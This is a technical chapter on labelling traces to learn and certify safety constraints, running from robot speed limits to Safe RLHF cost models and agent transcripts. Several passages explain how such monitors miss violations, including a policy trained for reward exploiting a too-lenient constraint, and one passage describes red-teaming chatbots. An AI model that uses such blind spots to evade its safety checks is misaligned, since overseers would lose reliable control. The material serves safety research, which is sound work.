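Adding a second expert at least doubles the labelling work. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators each chose one of four actions, from allowing to refusing, for 27,819 requests to AI systems and answers from them. They disagreed on 4,032, or 14.5%. The researchers sent these to adjudication, along with 932 cases in which the annotators agreed but an AI model's assessment differed. Reviewing those 932 is useful because they may include mistakes that both annotators made.

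Altogether, 18% of the items needed a further decision. At that rate, and at 20 seconds per judgement, a project with 1,000 traces would need about 12 hours of expert time instead of 5.6. It would probably need more, since disputed cases take longer to settle. A quicker plan is to have the second expert label a random sample of 100 traces, which takes about 33 minutes, and then decide whether the disagreement rate justifies labelling the rest.

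Letting the expert answer "unsure" keeps guesses out of the data. Suppose an expert is unsure about every run with a peak speed between 2.7 and 3.7 m/s. If the learner sets the limit at 2.7 m/s, it misses no violations, but it flags 16% of safe runs when peak speeds are spread evenly. The engineer can then use a more precise measurement to settle the unsure runs. If those runs were deleted instead, the remaining labels would fit any limit from 2.7 to 3.7 m/s, and the learner might choose one that is too high.

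Some traces have no right answer. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), six annotators labelled the thoughts and actions of AI agents, and 11 of the 243 items in the final set ended in a tie. The researchers dropped eight other items, four because the user's request was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. If many traces are like this, the safety rule itself is probably unclear, and the experts need to discuss it before labelling more.

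A higher penalty for missed violations makes the learner less likely to miss them, but it also increases the effect of wrong "unsafe" labels. In the example with 300 safe and 20 unsafe labels, counting the missed-violation rate three times as heavily raises the weight of each "unsafe" label from 15 to 45 times that of a "safe" one, so one wrong "unsafe" label can outweigh 44 correct "safe" ones. It makes sense to review the "unsafe" labels before raising the penalty.

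The penalty can also apply only to traces on which experts disagree. Xiang and colleagues trained a program to confirm the surgical safety step from video. They first set its threshold in the standard way, aiming to wrongly confirm no more than 10% of insufficient videos on average. It wrongly confirmed 8 (21%) of the 39 insufficient test videos that one expert had passed. They prove that, under their assumptions about how experts join a panel, even a program with perfect knowledge of expert opinion would concentrate its errors on disputed videos, because those are the insufficient videos that most resemble sufficient ones.

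They then chose a stricter threshold that had to meet the 10% limit separately for disputed videos and several other groups. With this threshold, the program wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39, but the share of sufficient videos that it confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. To apply such a limit, a project has to store each expert's vote as well as the majority verdict, which takes almost no extra effort.

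## Deciding when to stop and checking the result

An expert could label traces indefinitely, so a project needs a rule for when to stop. It also needs evidence, beyond the labels used to fit the constraint, that the finished constraint is accurate.

### When to stop labelling

Yifru and Baheri's loop ends once 90% of a round's rollouts are safe, or 75% in their hardest task. They chose this measure because it depends on both how well the learned constraint guides training and how well the policy obeys it. The result is hard to interpret for the same reason. A vehicle that never moves produces only safe rollouts, however wrong the constraint is. A badly trained policy can keep producing unsafe rollouts even under a perfect constraint, and the expert then has to keep labelling them although the constraint needs no more work.

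An engineer can tell whether the policy failed or the learned constraint missed a violation by comparing the constraint's classification of each rollout with the expert's, which takes no extra labels. If both classify a rollout as unsafe, the policy is at fault. If only the expert does, the constraint has missed a violation. Suppose five of 50 rollouts are unsafe and the constraint classifies all 50 as safe. The loop stops because 90% of the rollouts are safe, even though the constraint missed all five unsafe ones.

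A batch of 50 is also small. A policy that is unsafe on 20% of its runs has about a 5% chance of meeting the 90% threshold. The loop stops at the first pass, so if every policy were that unsafe, it would have a 36% chance of accepting one within nine rounds.

Roy and Huang's learner stops when no trace can distinguish its formula from any remaining candidate. This gives a much stronger guarantee. If the candidates include the true rule and every label is correct, the result is equivalent to the true rule. But the list of candidates has to be finite. Suppose the true rule is "a delivery eventually happens" and the candidates include "a delivery happens within n steps" for every n. The two rules agree on every trace the expert has labelled if n is larger than the length of the longest one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives such a case, in which no finite set of labelled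 traces separates a formula from every rule of the form "p happens within n steps". Limiting formula size avoids the problem by excluding large values of n.

If the threshold is on a continuous scale, labelling always leaves a range of possible values, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance. In the speed-limit example, where the true limit is 3.2 m/s, labelling could stop once that range is narrower than 0.1 m/s, since nobody can judge finer differences by eye.

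One way to decide when to stop is to fit several different constraints that all match the labels and count how many archived runs they classify differently. A high count means that the labels don't yet determine the constraint, and the check takes none of the expert's time. It is also more reliable than stopping when the fitted constraint no longer changes. If every new rollout peaks between 3.0 and 3.1 m/s, a learned limit of 3.35 m/s can stay the same for any number of rounds, because none of these rollouts could show that it is too high.

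Many projects will stop when the budget runs out. That doesn't show whether the learned constraint is accurate, so the engineer should report the range of constraints that still fit the labelled traces. The engineer should also set aside labels for testing before fitting begins, or there may be none left.

### Certifying a finished constraint

Certification is a test on fresh labels. In Roy and Huang's version, the engineer freezes the constraint, draws P traces at random from a stated source, and has the expert label them. The constraint fails as soon as it disagrees with a label. If it agrees with all P labels, its error is at most

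ln(1/δ) ÷ P

with confidence 1 − δ. The reasoning is the same as for the fitting formula. A constraint with an error above ε passes all P tests with a probability below e^(−εP), and setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so passing 60 tests shows that the error is at most 5%, and passing 300 shows that it is at most 1%. The fitting formula required 1,019 labels to guarantee an error of at most 5% for a template with sixteen blanks, because it had to cover every rule in the class. Certification covers only one rule, so 60 traces are enough for the 5% bound whether that rule is a speed limit or a neural network, and the bound holds even if the template was wrong.

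The confidence level applies to a single test. A constraint with an error above 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing a test on 60 fresh traces, but if an engineer tests ten such constraints, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. To allow for five attempts at 95% confidence overall, the engineer can set δ to 0.01 for each attempt, and each attempt then needs 93 fresh traces.

The bound doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. If one trace in 200 is unsafe, a constraint that classifies every trace as safe passes a 300-trace test 22% of the time. Showing that a constraint misses at most 5% of violations takes 60 unsafe traces. With one unsafe trace in 200, the expert would have to label about 12,000 random traces to find that many, which would take 67 hours at 20 seconds each.

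If the expert mislabels 10% of traces at random, even a perfect constraint has less than a 0.2% chance of agreeing with 60 labels in a row, so someone has to review each disagreement, preferably with measurements. A wrong label can also match a mistake by the constraint and hide it, which raises the bound for 60 traces from 5% to about 5.5%.

Systematic errors are more serious. An expert who wrongly believes the limit is 3.7 m/s will confirm a learned limit of 3.7 m/s in every test. A second expert or an independent measurement should therefore supply at least some of the test labels.

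### Why actively chosen traces can't serve as the test

The learner picks a constraint that fits its labels, so agreement with those labels is not evidence that the constraint is accurate. In Roy and Huang's work, the learner's working hypothesis matches every label even halfway through learning, when it is often wrong.

New labels on actively chosen traces don't give a valid error rate either, because active learning selects difficult traces far more often than they occur in normal operation. Suppose the learned limit is 3.35 m/s. The constraint misclassifies 37.5% of runs with peak speeds spread evenly between 3.1 and 3.5 m/s, but only 1.5% of runs with peak speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s. Runs near the limit help find mistakes, but estimating how often mistakes will occur requires runs sampled at random from normal operation.

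The last batch in Yifru and Baheri's loop comes closer to a valid test, because the learner fits the constraint before the expert labels that batch. However, the loop ends only when a batch looks good, so the last batch tends to overstate how good the constraint is. Labelling one more batch after the loop stops would avoid this bias.

### Mistakes that random tests rarely find

Roy and Huang tested certification on formulas from 720 runs of their learner, with a simulated expert. The learner had used the top-3 rule, which often made it stop too early. It had returned the wrong formula in 44 runs with free traces and in 135 runs in the simulated worlds.

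For free traces, the tests were random sequences of events with an average length of five. Thirty tests exposed 38 of the 44 wrong formulas, and 60 tests exposed all of them. In the simulated worlds, the test traces came from an agent that took random actions for ten steps on average. Here, 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The 300 tests exposed all 15 wrong formulas in a world with a locked door, but only 6 of 105 in the office and none of 15 in the taxi world. No correct formula failed a test.

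Random behaviour almost never produced the traces on which the wrong formulas differed from the right ones. The office is a 12 by 9 grid divided into twelve rooms, and one of the rules requires the agent to fetch coffee and then take it to a particular place. An agent that moves at random for ten steps will hardly ever do this. On nearly every test trace, the correct rule therefore gives the same result as a wrong formula that rejects everything.

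The certification bound still held. Roy and Huang estimated from 20,000 further rollouts that none of the undetected formulas had an error above 0.2%, which is below the 1% bound that 300 tests can establish. Exposing an error of 0.2% with 95% probability would take about 1,500 tests.

Training a policy can make such a rare mistake common. An agent trained to fetch coffee will do so on most runs, so a formula that wrongly rejects those runs would be wrong most of the time.

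Missed violations can become common in the same way. With peak speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, a learned limit of 3.35 m/s has a 40% chance of passing 60 tests. If a policy rewarded for speed then drives at 3.3 m/s on every run, every run is unsafe and the constraint flags none of them. Training can lead a policy towards such mistakes, because a constraint that is too lenient often allows unsafe behaviour that earns extra reward. The test traces should therefore come from the policy that will be used, and the constraint should be tested again whenever that policy changes.

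### Equivalence relative to an environment

Two formulas are equivalent relative to an environment if they give the same verdict on every trace possible in that environment. The two taxi rules, which differ only in whether they mention the pickup before the delivery, are equivalent in this sense. This kind of equivalence is a stronger result than passing a certification test, since it also covers traces that rarely occur, but it is weaker than ordinary equivalence, which also covers impossible traces.

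When Roy and Huang's learner compared every candidate, it established this kind of equivalence by searching a complete model of each world. In the simulated worlds, it discarded about 300 candidates per run because no possible trace separated them from its hypothesis, compared with 12 to 20 with free traces. It returned the target formula itself in 30 of 80 runs, compared with 85 of 100 with free traces. The other formulas it returned agreed with the target on every possible trace, though some of them may have been the same rule written differently.

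The models had between 62 and 154 states, so a complete search was feasible. No such model exists for a real road, and random driving that reveals no difference between two formulas doesn't prove they are equivalent. Where a complete search is possible, it should come before certification. On average, it took fewer than four more labels than the top-3 rule, while even a short certification test takes 60. Certification is still useful afterwards because the search is reliable only if the labels are correct and the list contains the true rule.

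### Checking a formula by reading it

Reading the learned formula would be quicker than labelling hundreds of test traces, but people are not very good at it. In the 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants correctly answered 45% of questions about STL rules. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples first.

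The 55 participants were mostly volunteers from the general public, and each judged ten formulas. Each formula restricted how a robot could move in a grid game. The robot won if it reached a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Participants had to decide whether the robot would win on every route the formula allowed.

One group answered without drawing routes first. The other two groups had to draw routes that satisfied the formula before answering. They drew three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the formula.

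| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. These results leave out eight participants who gave up. In the group without checking, 34% of the routes didn't satisfy the formula. When a formula was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn routes more often than right answers did. Participants who drew correct routes but answered wrongly may have found three winning routes and assumed that no losing route existed.

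Approval by a reader with 65% accuracy adds little assurance. If 80% of learned formulas are right and the reader is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, 88% of the formulas the reader approves will be right. Expertise may not help much. In the 2023 experiment, people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Both experiments used an artificial game, and most participants were new to formal logic. The formulas in the 2024 experiment also had between 43 and 97 symbols. An engineer who knows the vehicle could probably check a single speed limit much more reliably.

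People may find it easier to judge whether one trace satisfies a formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers who knew temporal logic and found that both groups made similar mistakes. Siu and colleagues reanalysed that study's questions about single traces and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although people had more trouble recognising traces that broke the formula. The comparison is loose because Greenman and colleagues' participants had relevant training and chose between two answers instead of three.

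Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing reviewers traces that only just satisfy the formula, since these are likely to reveal unintended cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula. The researchers found it useful for correcting their formulas about dangerous driving situations, though this is only their own experience.

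Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) later built a system that translates written requirements into temporal logic and asks users to accept or reject traces on which the candidate formulas differ. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, they report up to 10.8 times less manual checking than with earlier tools.

In a user study for *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic could use formal queries through an interface to find examples of an agent's behaviour, but some ignored the conditions on what happened between the start and end of a trace. Safety rules often consist of such conditions, so a reviewer could approve a formula after overlooking its most important part.

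### Dividing a budget of 400 labels

At 20 seconds each, 400 labels take about 2.2 hours. Suppose the template has four blanks with 20 possible values each, and the expert mislabels 10% of traces at random. Whenever the expert's label disagrees with the constraint during the test, the trace gets a careful review, which takes as long as five labels and always gives the right answer. If the constraint is correct, about one test trace in ten needs a review, so each test trace takes as long as 1.5 labels on average.

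The table compares four ways of dividing the budget. The last column gives the 95% confidence bound on the error if the test finds no mistakes in the constraint.

| How the learner fits the constraint | Fitting | Repeats | Testing | Traces tested | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traces, no test | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No tested bound |
| Random traces | 300 | 0 | 100 | 66 | 5.0% |
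| Binary search, one label per run | 20 | 0 | 380 | 253 | 1.3% |
| Binary search, five labels per run | 20 | 80 | 300 | 200 | 1.7% |

If all 400 labels are used for fitting, the formula for random labelling errors guarantees an error of at most 9.4%. This holds only if the template contains the true rule and the expert's mistakes are random, and no labels remain to check either assumption. Using 100 of the labels for testing instead gives a smaller upper bound on the error if the constraint passes the test, and this bound doesn't depend on the template.

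Binary search without repeats could achieve the lowest bound, but at least one of its 20 labels has an 88% chance of being wrong. If one is, the constraint would probably fail the test after most of the budget had been used. Labelling each run five times and taking the majority lowers that chance to 16% and raises the bound only from 1.3% to 1.7%. This seems the best way to divide the budget if the engineer can produce the requested runs and search for each threshold separately.

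Some of the test traces may be worth holding back in case the first attempt fails. The 200 traces could be split into two tests of 100, each with δ = 0.025. A constraint that passes either test then has an error of at most 4.1%, so allowing a second attempt more than doubles the bound.

None of these divisions provides much information about missed violations. If 5% of traces are unsafe, the 200 test traces include about ten unsafe ones. Even if the constraint catches all ten, it could still miss about 30% of violations in general.

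### After the policy or the environment changes

Labelling 60 rollouts of a new policy takes 20 minutes and gives a new 5% bound if the constraint passes. During operation, the expert can keep labelling a small random sample. If the expert labels ten runs a week and the constraint's error rate has risen to 20%, there is an 89% chance of a disagreement in the first week. If the error rate has risen only to 5%, it takes six weeks to reach a 95% chance of seeing one. The sample must include runs that the constraint classifies as safe, because reviewing only flagged runs can reveal false alarms but not missed violations.

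Unlabelled data can give an earlier warning. If more runs come close to the learned limit, or more states are unlike any in the labelled traces, the engineer can have the expert label extra runs straight away.

When the environment changes but the safety rule stays the same, the old labels remain valid. But the new conditions may allow traces that distinguish formulas that used to be equivalent. For example, Roy and Huang switched off rain and passenger relocation in the taxi simulator, and switching them back on could change which traces are possible. An engineer who keeps the discarded candidates can repeat the search in the new environment and ask the expert only about traces on which the candidates now differ.

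Sometimes the safety rule changes, for instance when a wet floor lowers the safe speed. If the new conditions can only make driving more dangerous, runs labelled unsafe are still unsafe, and only the "safe" labels need review. With 300 safe runs sorted by peak speed, binary search finds the new boundary among them in nine labels. The expert has to imagine each recorded run on a wet floor, though, so a few cautious new runs should confirm the result. From then on, the traces should also record whether the floor is wet, or the old and new labels will appear to contradict each other.

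## Safety labels for language models

The language model is the policy. For a chatbot, a trace is a prompt and the model's response. For an AI agent, which can also open files, run programs or send messages, the trace is a transcript of everything it wrote and did. People can label these traces much as they label a robot's runs, but nobody can write "don't help anyone commit a crime" as a limit on a measured quantity, so the constraint is usually a neural network that reads the text and returns a verdict or a cost.

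The labels depend on a written policy, which people can interpret in different ways. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) published safety labels for 265,000 pairs of prompts and responses, which people and an AI model labelled jointly. When *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a different written policy to responses from this dataset, some of the labels flipped. Most of the affected responses stated facts neutrally, but those facts could help someone do harm. More labels can't settle such cases, so the policy has to cover them, preferably with examples.

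Violations in ordinary use are also rare and take many forms. Suppose one response in 200 is unsafe and one unsafe response in 100 involves animal abuse. Finding ten examples of animal abuse would require labelling about 200,000 randomly chosen responses, which would take about 1,100 hours at 20 seconds each. Researchers therefore use prompts likely to provoke harmful responses.

A classifier trained on such data can look better than it will be in use. Ji and colleagues trained one that caught 94% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 7.65% of safe ones. If 50 of 10,000 responses were unsafe, it would catch 47 of them and raise about 760 false alarms. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary conversations, because the safe responses in the dataset mostly answer provocative prompts.

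### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Annotators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to earn a high reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate safety constraint. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

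The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, whose output is positive for an unsafe response and negative for a safe one. For a pair in which response 1 is the more harmful, training minimises

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

Here σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, C is a response's cost, and s is +1 if its label is "unsafe" and −1 if its label is "safe". The first term rewards the correct order, and the other two reward the correct signs. The safety labels therefore fix the zero point of the cost scale, as they do in Li and colleagues' later method for control tasks.

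Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Even the stricter limit allows some harmful responses. For example, if 90 responses have a cost of −4.5 each and 10 harmful ones have a cost of +10 each, the average is −3.05, which meets the limit.

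Safe RLHF uses a penalty weight λ, as Yifru and Baheri's loop does, but here λ can fall as well as rise:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit)

With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to 0.92. Once the chatbot is safe enough by this measure, training can again give more weight to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well. Using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less, so the rankings seem to add useful information to the labels. GPT-4 judged the responses in both comparisons.

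Dai and colleagues repeated the process for three rounds, starting with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. In each round, they had annotators label the current model's responses, then trained the reward and cost models on those labels. The three rounds produced about 95,000 pairs of responses. These pairs overlap, since ranking six responses to one prompt yields 15 pairs, so they contain less information than 95,000 separate comparisons would.

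Both responses were unsafe in 44% of pairs in the first round, but in only 6% in the third. Violations became rarer as the policy improved, as they had in Saunders and colleagues' Atari games. From the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to make the current model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. These prompts helped uncover new violations, but someone had to think of each line of attack.

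On a separate set of prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. This is stronger evidence than most control experiments offer, because people judged the final policy's own behaviour. But many of the test prompts targeted the same 14 categories as the training labels, so the test could easily miss harms outside those categories.

### How far annotators agreed

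Dai and colleagues' experiment supports asking annotators about safety separately from helpfulness. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and less than 80% of the overall preferences. Lin and Brown point out that Safe RLHF needs separate labels, which ordinary preference data lack. For a new project, the improved agreement seems worth the extra question.

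*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different pairs of prompts and responses, an average of more than three labels per pair. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but only 60.91% of comparisons of harmlessness. If these figures show how often two people gave the same answer, and their errors were random, the error rates were about 10% for verdicts and 27% for comparisons. By Angluin and Laird's factor, the higher error rate would require almost three times as many answers as the lower one.

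This contrasts with the studies cited by Shah and colleagues, in which people compared things more accurately than they labelled them. The difficulty of the pairs probably explains much of the difference. Annotators already knew each response's safety label when they ranked it, and the rules required them to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. Most disagreements must therefore have been about two safe responses or two unsafe ones, which may have differed only slightly. A project that needs only a runtime monitor can probably skip these comparisons, but one that trains a chatbot may still need them, given how poorly the plain classifier worked in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

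Labelling on this scale takes a lot of time even when the texts are short. In an early version of the dataset, a prompt and its response together had about 75 words, which take about 19 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. At 20 seconds per label, the 333,963 safety labels alone would take about 1,855 hours.

Getting consistent labels took Dai and colleagues a lot of work. Only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled labels. These checks catch careless annotators, but they also train annotators to follow the researchers' interpretation of the policy, including any mistakes in it. Dai and colleagues give this risk of bias as one reason for not demanding complete agreement.

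### What later methods changed

Anyone who reuses these datasets has to keep the safety labels as well as the rankings, because the safer of two responses may still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to check 43,452 pairs from the *PKU-SafeRLHF* data. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini may have applied a stricter policy than the original annotators, but a chatbot trained only to imitate the preferred responses would probably learn some harmful behaviour.

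Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method sets aside some prompts before training. Afterwards, it calculates the cost of the chatbot's responses to those prompts and an upper bound on the average:

upper bound = average cost + t × s ÷ √m

Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot. Training uses a stricter limit than the test, so the chatbot is more likely to pass.

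With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the average cost must be about 0.1 below the limit to pass. With 100 prompts, it must be about 0.65 below. More test prompts therefore let the chatbot pass with an average cost closer to the limit, and they need no new human labels because the cost model scores the responses.

The test can't replace certification with fresh human labels, because if the cost model gives a harmful kind of response a low cost, both training and the test will accept it. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

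The cost model's zero point is also a problem. Chittepu and colleagues trained the model only on comparisons, without the two terms that use safety labels. Costs of 7 for an unsafe response and 4 for a safe one therefore fit the data exactly as well as costs of 2 and −1, even though 7 and 4 are both above a limit of zero. Passing the test shows that the average cost is below the limit, but not that the limit separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Keeping Dai and colleagues' two terms would largely fix this without new labels, since the dataset already includes safety verdicts.

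In 30 trials with a small model, every chatbot passed the test and also met the limit on a larger set of held-out prompts. Even if the trials were independent, 30 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%, the method's stated maximum. GPT-4o-mini, rather than human judges, compared responses to 100 prompts for harmlessness, and one of the new chatbots beat its Safe RLHF counterpart on 46, lost on 29 and tied on 25.

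*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors to Safe RLHF. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. These changes affect how a chatbot uses the feedback, so they don't by themselves reduce the number of labels needed for an accurate constraint.

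### Fewer labels from experts

Google Research reported in 2025 that it had greatly reduced the labelled data needed to train a classifier that detects unsafe advertisements. An existing language model first labels a large pool of advertisements as safe or unsafe. A program then clusters similar advertisements within each group. Where a safe cluster overlaps an unsafe one, the program picks pairs of similar advertisements with opposite labels and sends them to experts for review. The model trains on the experts' labels, and the process repeats.

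The boundary between safe and unsafe probably passes close to both advertisements in each pair, so the pair helps locate it, like the two ends of the remaining range in a binary search.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), summarises how Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. If each label took 20 seconds, labelling time would fall from 556 hours to at most 2.5 hours. With the expert labels, a model with 3.25 billion parameters matched the experts' judgements 55% to 65% better. This improvement is relative, so an agreement score of 0.40, for example, would rise to between 0.62 and 0.66. It doesn't show that the model was accurate enough to rely on, or that a smaller model would improve as much.

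The experiment reduced the number of labels by a factor of 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to the largest reduction in Google's production systems. In the same comparison, experts replaced crowdworkers and the program chose the advertisements, so part of the improvement may come from more accurate labels. A fairer test of the selection method would have the same experts label a few hundred randomly chosen advertisements.

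The procedure needs experts who agree closely, because it sends them the cases that are hardest to tell apart. Before starting, a project could have two experts label the same sample of close pairs. If they often disagree, the project should clarify the policy before collecting more labels.

The procedure may also miss violations that the model labels safe with high confidence. Suppose a new kind of scam looks like an ordinary shop advertisement, and the model labels every example safe. No unsafe cluster would overlap these advertisements, so experts would never see them. Adding some randomly chosen advertisements and user complaints to each round would give experts a chance to notice the scam.

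### Labelling agent transcripts

Google's savings are for single texts, and whole agent transcripts take longer to label. A transcript of 5,000 words takes about 21 minutes to read. At that rate, labelling 400 transcripts would take about 139 hours, compared with 2.2 hours for 400 short traces, and a certification test on 60 transcripts would take 21 hours. Each label avoided by choosing the right transcripts would therefore save far more time than one avoided for short texts.

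It is also harder to tell what an "unsafe" label refers to when the transcript is long. Dai and colleagues worked only with single responses and assigned the whole cost at the end of each one. That may be precise enough for a 60-word response, but an agent might take 50 actions, only one of them harmful. Sometimes actions are harmful only in combination. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may both be fine, but emailing the file's contents to a stranger is not. Annotators could mark the actions that led to their verdict, which would take little extra time once they had read the transcript.

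People have labelled whole agent runs in 2026 studies, but in much smaller numbers. The disagreement rates in *LPS-Bench* and *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, for example, each come from fewer than 220 runs. These rates measure how consistently people judge a run, not how many labels a learner needs to fit a constraint. The evidence for large label savings comes from single texts, so it doesn't establish that the same savings are possible for whole agent runs.

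Some rules for agents may not need a neural classifier. The rule "Never send a file outside the company before the user approves" depends only on the order of a few actions, which the agent's log already records. Roy and Huang's learner could in principle find such a rule by having an expert judge short sequences of actions, each of which takes seconds. This approach would need testing with real agents and human experts. A classifier would still have to check what the agent writes, since an approved email can contain harmful advice.
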